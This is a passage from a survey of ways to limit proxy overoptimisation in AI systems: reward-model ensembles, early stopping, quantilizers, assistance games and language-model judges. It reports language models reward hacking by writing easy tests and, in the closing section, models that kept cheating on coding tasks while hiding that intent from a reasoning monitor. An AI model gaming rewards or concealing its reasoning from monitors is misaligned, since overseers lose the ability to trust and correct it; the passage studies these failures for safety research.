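Designers can also require a system to do well on several proxies. With language models, they can train several reward models and score each answer by the lowest score it receives. Suppose three reward models give one answer 0.7, 0.6 and 0.7, and another 0.3, 0.2 and 3.0. The second answer has the higher average, but the first ranks higher because its lowest score is 0.6, compared with 0.2 for the second.

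Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this rule in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a large gold reward model to stand in for human judgement. The rule almost eliminated overoptimisation when a program picked the best of many drafts. With reinforcement learning, the rule reduced overoptimisation on its own and prevented it when combined with a small KL penalty.

The method works best if the proxies make different mistakes. If each of three graders independently misjudges one draft in a thousand, all three misjudge only one in a billion. But if they learned the same fault from the same raters, all three still misjudge one in a thousand. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that combining reward models reduced reward hacking without eliminating it, because the models shared some errors. Neth notes more generally that a whole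 set of proxies can miss a feature that nobody can measure.

### Stopping early

Another approach keeps the proxy but stops optimising it before true value falls. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derive a rule for when to stop. They represent each policy by its visit counts, which measure how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible visit counts form a solid with flat faces, and a reward function corresponds to a direction in this space. The further a policy lies in that direction, the more reward it earns.

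An optimiser starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction. If the true reward's direction is less than 90° from the proxy's, true reward rises at first. When the optimiser reaches a face, it cannot go straight on, so it slides along the face in a direction that still raises the proxy. Each new face turns it further from the proxy's direction, and eventually its movement may lower the true reward.

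Suppose the true reward points 30° away from the proxy, but the designers do not know on which side. The table gives the gain per unit of distance travelled.

| Angle between movement and proxy | Proxy gain | True gain if the optimiser turns away from the true reward | True gain if it turns towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 40° | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.98 |
| 70° | 0.34 | −0.17 | 0.77 |

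The rule is to stop when the proxy gain falls below sin *θ*, where *θ* is the largest angle the designers think possible between the proxy and the true reward. Here *θ* is 30° and sin *θ* is 0.5, so the optimiser stops before the last row. Stopping there avoids a loss if the optimiser has turned away from the true reward, but gives up a large gain if it has turned towards the true reward.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids and random networks of states. Without the rule, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 cases. The rule prevented the fall every time, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. They therefore recommend it mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

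The guarantee depends on *θ*. If the true angle is larger than the designers assumed, the result can be as bad as unlimited optimisation. Designers could estimate the angle from expert judgements of true reward, or from the amount of data behind a learned proxy. Karwowski and colleagues provide the kind of principled limit on optimisation that *Take Goodhart Seriously* calls for, but designers can use it only if they can already bound their proxy's error.

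Neth considers a weaker rule that requires only knowing whether things are getting better or worse. People optimise the best proxy they have, stop when true utility starts to fall, build a better proxy and repeat. This prevents a long decline if people notice the decline, attribute it to the right cause and can switch the system off. It does not guarantee the best outcome, or even an improvement, since true utility might fall immediately. Delayed effects also make a decline hard to notice and attribute. Facebook's experiment with fewer quality terms, in which activity rose before it fell, would have misled a company following this rule.

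### Quantilizers

Optimisers can do harm by finding extreme actions that nobody anticipated. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced a proposal by the researcher Jessica Taylor for a quantilizer, a system that avoids this by choosing at random among fairly good actions. It takes a base distribution of actions, such as those people ordinarily take, and ranks them by the proxy. It then picks from the top share *q*, choosing common actions more often than rare ones. If *q* is 1, it imitates people. As *q* approaches zero, it becomes an optimiser restricted to actions that people sometimes take.

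Suppose a company has records of 1,000 sales chats by its staff, with proxy scores spread evenly from 0.1 to 100. The highest-scoring chat contains a fraudulent promise that would cost the company £50,000.

| Method | Average score | Chance of fraud | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate any chat | 50 | 0.1% | £50 |
| Choose from the top 10% | 95 | 1% | £500 |
| Choose from the top 1% | 99.6 | 10% | £5,000 |
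| Always copy the best | 100 | 100% | £50,000 |

A quantilizer never takes an action more than 1/*q* times as often as the base distribution does. Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution, or 10 times for a quantilizer that uses the top 10%. This bound covers any kind of harm, including kinds no one has thought of. Picking the best of *n* drafts from a language model has a similar bound, since it makes any draft at most *n* times as likely.

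With the scores in this example, a quantilizer seems to lose few sales. It would lose far more if one honest chat had sold a thousand times as much as the others, because choosing at random from the top 10% would select that chat only once in 100 times. A quantilizer also never takes an action outside its base distribution, so it could not discover a cure that no scientist would have tried.

The bound also weakens over a series of choices. A system that chooses from the top 10% at each of five steps can make a harmful sequence up to 100,000 times as likely. Choosing among complete plans keeps the factor at 10, but requires a trustworthy distribution of complete plans. *Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple, and asks where such a distribution would come from. Ordinary behaviour may also become harmful when a machine repeats it on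 a large scale.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that whether quantilizers have the best guarantee depends on how the proxy can be wrong. They do if the proxy may greatly overrate actions but can underrate them only by a limited amount. If the reverse is true, either imitation or full optimisation has a better guarantee. If both kinds of error are unlimited, only imitation has a guarantee.

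Carey tested quantilizers in three simple games. In one, a hopping robot earned proxy reward for leaning forward, and the optimiser made it lean until it fell over. The quantilizers beat the optimiser in all three games. With the hopping robot, quantilizers that used the top 1% of human demonstrations also clearly beat imitation, but in the other two games quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The quantilizers had to learn from samples of human play, so they only approximated the system in the proofs.

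Cross and colleagues nevertheless regard quantilizers as a promising defence against catastrophic proxies, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that optimising less hard reduces performance too much, because it restricts an agent's planning in both good and bad directions.

One approach is to limit how far ahead training rewards an agent for planning. For example, suppose a language model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Ordinary training can reward it for writing easy tests, because its program will pass them. Farquhar and colleagues instead use an overseer's approval as the feedback on each step and ignore later outcomes, so easy tests earn no credit for the passes that follow. This prevented such multi-step reward hacking in their experiments. Karwowski and colleagues also found that true reward fell less for agents with shorter horizons.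 But the overseer's approval is itself a proxy, and an agent can still exploit mistakes in it one step at a time.

### How much information a fixed objective needs

Designers might hope to avoid all these limits by specifying a good enough objective at the start. Marklund and colleagues calculate how much information this would take if the system is highly capable and its objective scores outcomes. They define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines:

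- One is the best policy anyone could choose without information about the environment or the designer's wishes. A humanoid robot with an untrained network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless.
- The other is a system that knows its environment perfectly but optimises a reward unrelated to what anyone wants. It might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable.

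Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these baselines. "Catastrophic" can therefore mean anything from human extinction to results moderately worse than those of a robot lying on the floor.

In the simplest version of their model, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. Let *s* be the share of outcomes that are safe, *a* the chance that any particular outcome is attainable, and *V* the required probability of a safe result. The objective must then contain at least

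(1/*a*) × [*V* log₂(*V*/*s*) + (1 − *V*) log₂((1 − *V*)/(1 − *s*))]

bits of information about the designer's preferences. The part in square brackets reflects the difficulty of picking out a safe outcome. The factor 1/*a* arises because most safe outcomes turn out to be unattainable, so the designer has to describe many alternatives.

Suppose *V* is one half, one outcome in a thousand is safe and one in a billion is attainable. The objective then needs about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. A person's choice between two answers supplies at most one bit, so the objective would take at least 4 billion comparisons to specify. If only one outcome in 2^1,000,000 is safe, the objective needs about 60 terabytes. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the objective for a coding agent might need millions or billions of terabytes. They base this estimate on the information needed to describe an outcome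 completely, but picking out a safe outcome may take far less.

The proof also assumes that people's preferences contain no information about which outcomes are attainable. That seems doubtful, because people have built brakes, locks and circuit breakers to make bad outcomes harder to reach. Preferences are also more regular than the model allows, and human writing already contains much information about their patterns. The calculation therefore gives a good reason to distrust a fixed objective under extreme optimisation, but not a reliable estimate of what a real system would need.

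Marklund and colleagues show that optimising even a proxy with very little information can beat the best uninformed policy if the optimisation pressure is right, a result they call Goldilocks' law. The system stays close to uninformed policies and shifts slightly towards those the proxy favours. The only condition is that some of the best uninformed policies may turn out to be better than others. The theorem gives no method for finding the right pressure, and the guaranteed improvement could be tiny.

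The paper's impossibility result covers only objectives that designers fix in advance. Marklund and colleagues suggest that a system could do better by learning people's preferences as it acts, whether from designers' corrections, from asking about outcomes it is unsure of, or from its surroundings.

### Making the system uncertain about its objective

Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues (2016) turned this idea into a mathematical game, of a kind now often called an assistance game, in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A person and a machine share one objective, the person's own reward, but only the person knows what it is. The machine starts with several possible objectives and treats the person's behaviour as evidence about which is right. It then chooses the action with the highest expected reward, given what it has learned.

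In principle, a system in an assistance game acts on what it learns about a person's values, because its score is how well the outcome serves her. Learning that she hates an outcome lowers the expected score of actions that lead to it.

Uncertainty can also give the machine a reason to accept correction, as Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues showed in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Suppose a machine assigns a 60% chance to an action being worth 50 to its user and a 40% chance to it being worth −50. Acting immediately has an expected value of 10. If the user knows which is true and will stop a bad action, letting her decide has an expected value of 0.6 × 50 = 30. If she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, that value falls to 30 − 50*e*, so the machine should defer to her only if *e* is below 0.4. A machine that overestimates *e* may therefore act without asking her.

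A wrong model of human behaviour can also lead the machine to assign high probability to the wrong values. Suppose a feed initially assigns a 50% probability to a user enjoying gossip. She does not enjoy it, but she watches it on impulse on 8 evenings out of 10.

| Feed's model of behaviour | Chance of watching if she enjoys it | Chance of watching if she does not | Belief that she enjoys it after 10 evenings |
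|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores impulse | 90% | 10% | Over 99.999% |
| Includes impulse | 90% | 80% | 39% |

The feed remains uncertain with the better model, so asking her is still useful. The worse model leaves it almost no uncertainty, and more data would only reduce that further, so the feed acts much like an ordinary system optimising the wrong proxy.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that if people may be irrational, their preferences cannot be worked out from behaviour alone, because different combinations of preferences and mistakes can produce the same actions. Asking people what they want helps, but the machine then needs a model of when their answers are reliable. Neth doubts that learning preferences is any easier than constructing a good proxy. Assistance games still have an advantage, because the machine can keep correcting its objective as long as it has not ruled out people's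 true preferences.

### Using a language model's judgement as the reward

Barnett proposed using a language model's judgements of value to reward another system. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested a version of this in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They gave a model written principles and asked it which of two answers fitted them better. They then trained a reward model, using the model's choices to judge harmlessness and human choices to judge helpfulness. The assistant trained this way was less harmful than one trained on human feedback alone, and it usually explained its objections instead of evading questions.

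But with too much training, the assistant began to reply too harshly to harmful requests and to add stock reassurances to many answers. Although the judge had the relevant concepts, optimisation still produced answers that it scored highly but that were no better for people.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used one language model to monitor another's reasoning on coding tasks for plans to cheat. The monitor detected these plans well when its judgements did not affect training. When the researchers penalised the model for reasoning that the monitor flagged, a limited amount of training reduced cheating. Under stronger optimisation, the model often kept cheating without revealing its intention in its reasoning.

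A judge's accuracy before training may therefore not predict its accuracy afterwards. In the experiment with performance targets, models condemned 83% of their own violations. Suppose a judge likewise catches 83 of 100 ways to cheat. Training discourages those 83 but can make the other 17 more common. If the system still cheats, the judge will catch a falling share of the cheating.

The feed experiments put much less pressure on their judges, because they used language models to rank existing posts and did not train anyone to write posts that the models would rank highly. If a platform adopted such a ranking permanently, creators would have a reason to learn what ranks well. Developers can use several judges, limit training and keep checking results with people whose judgements are not used in the reward. If developers later add those judgements to the reward, they will need new checks that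 training has not yet optimised against.
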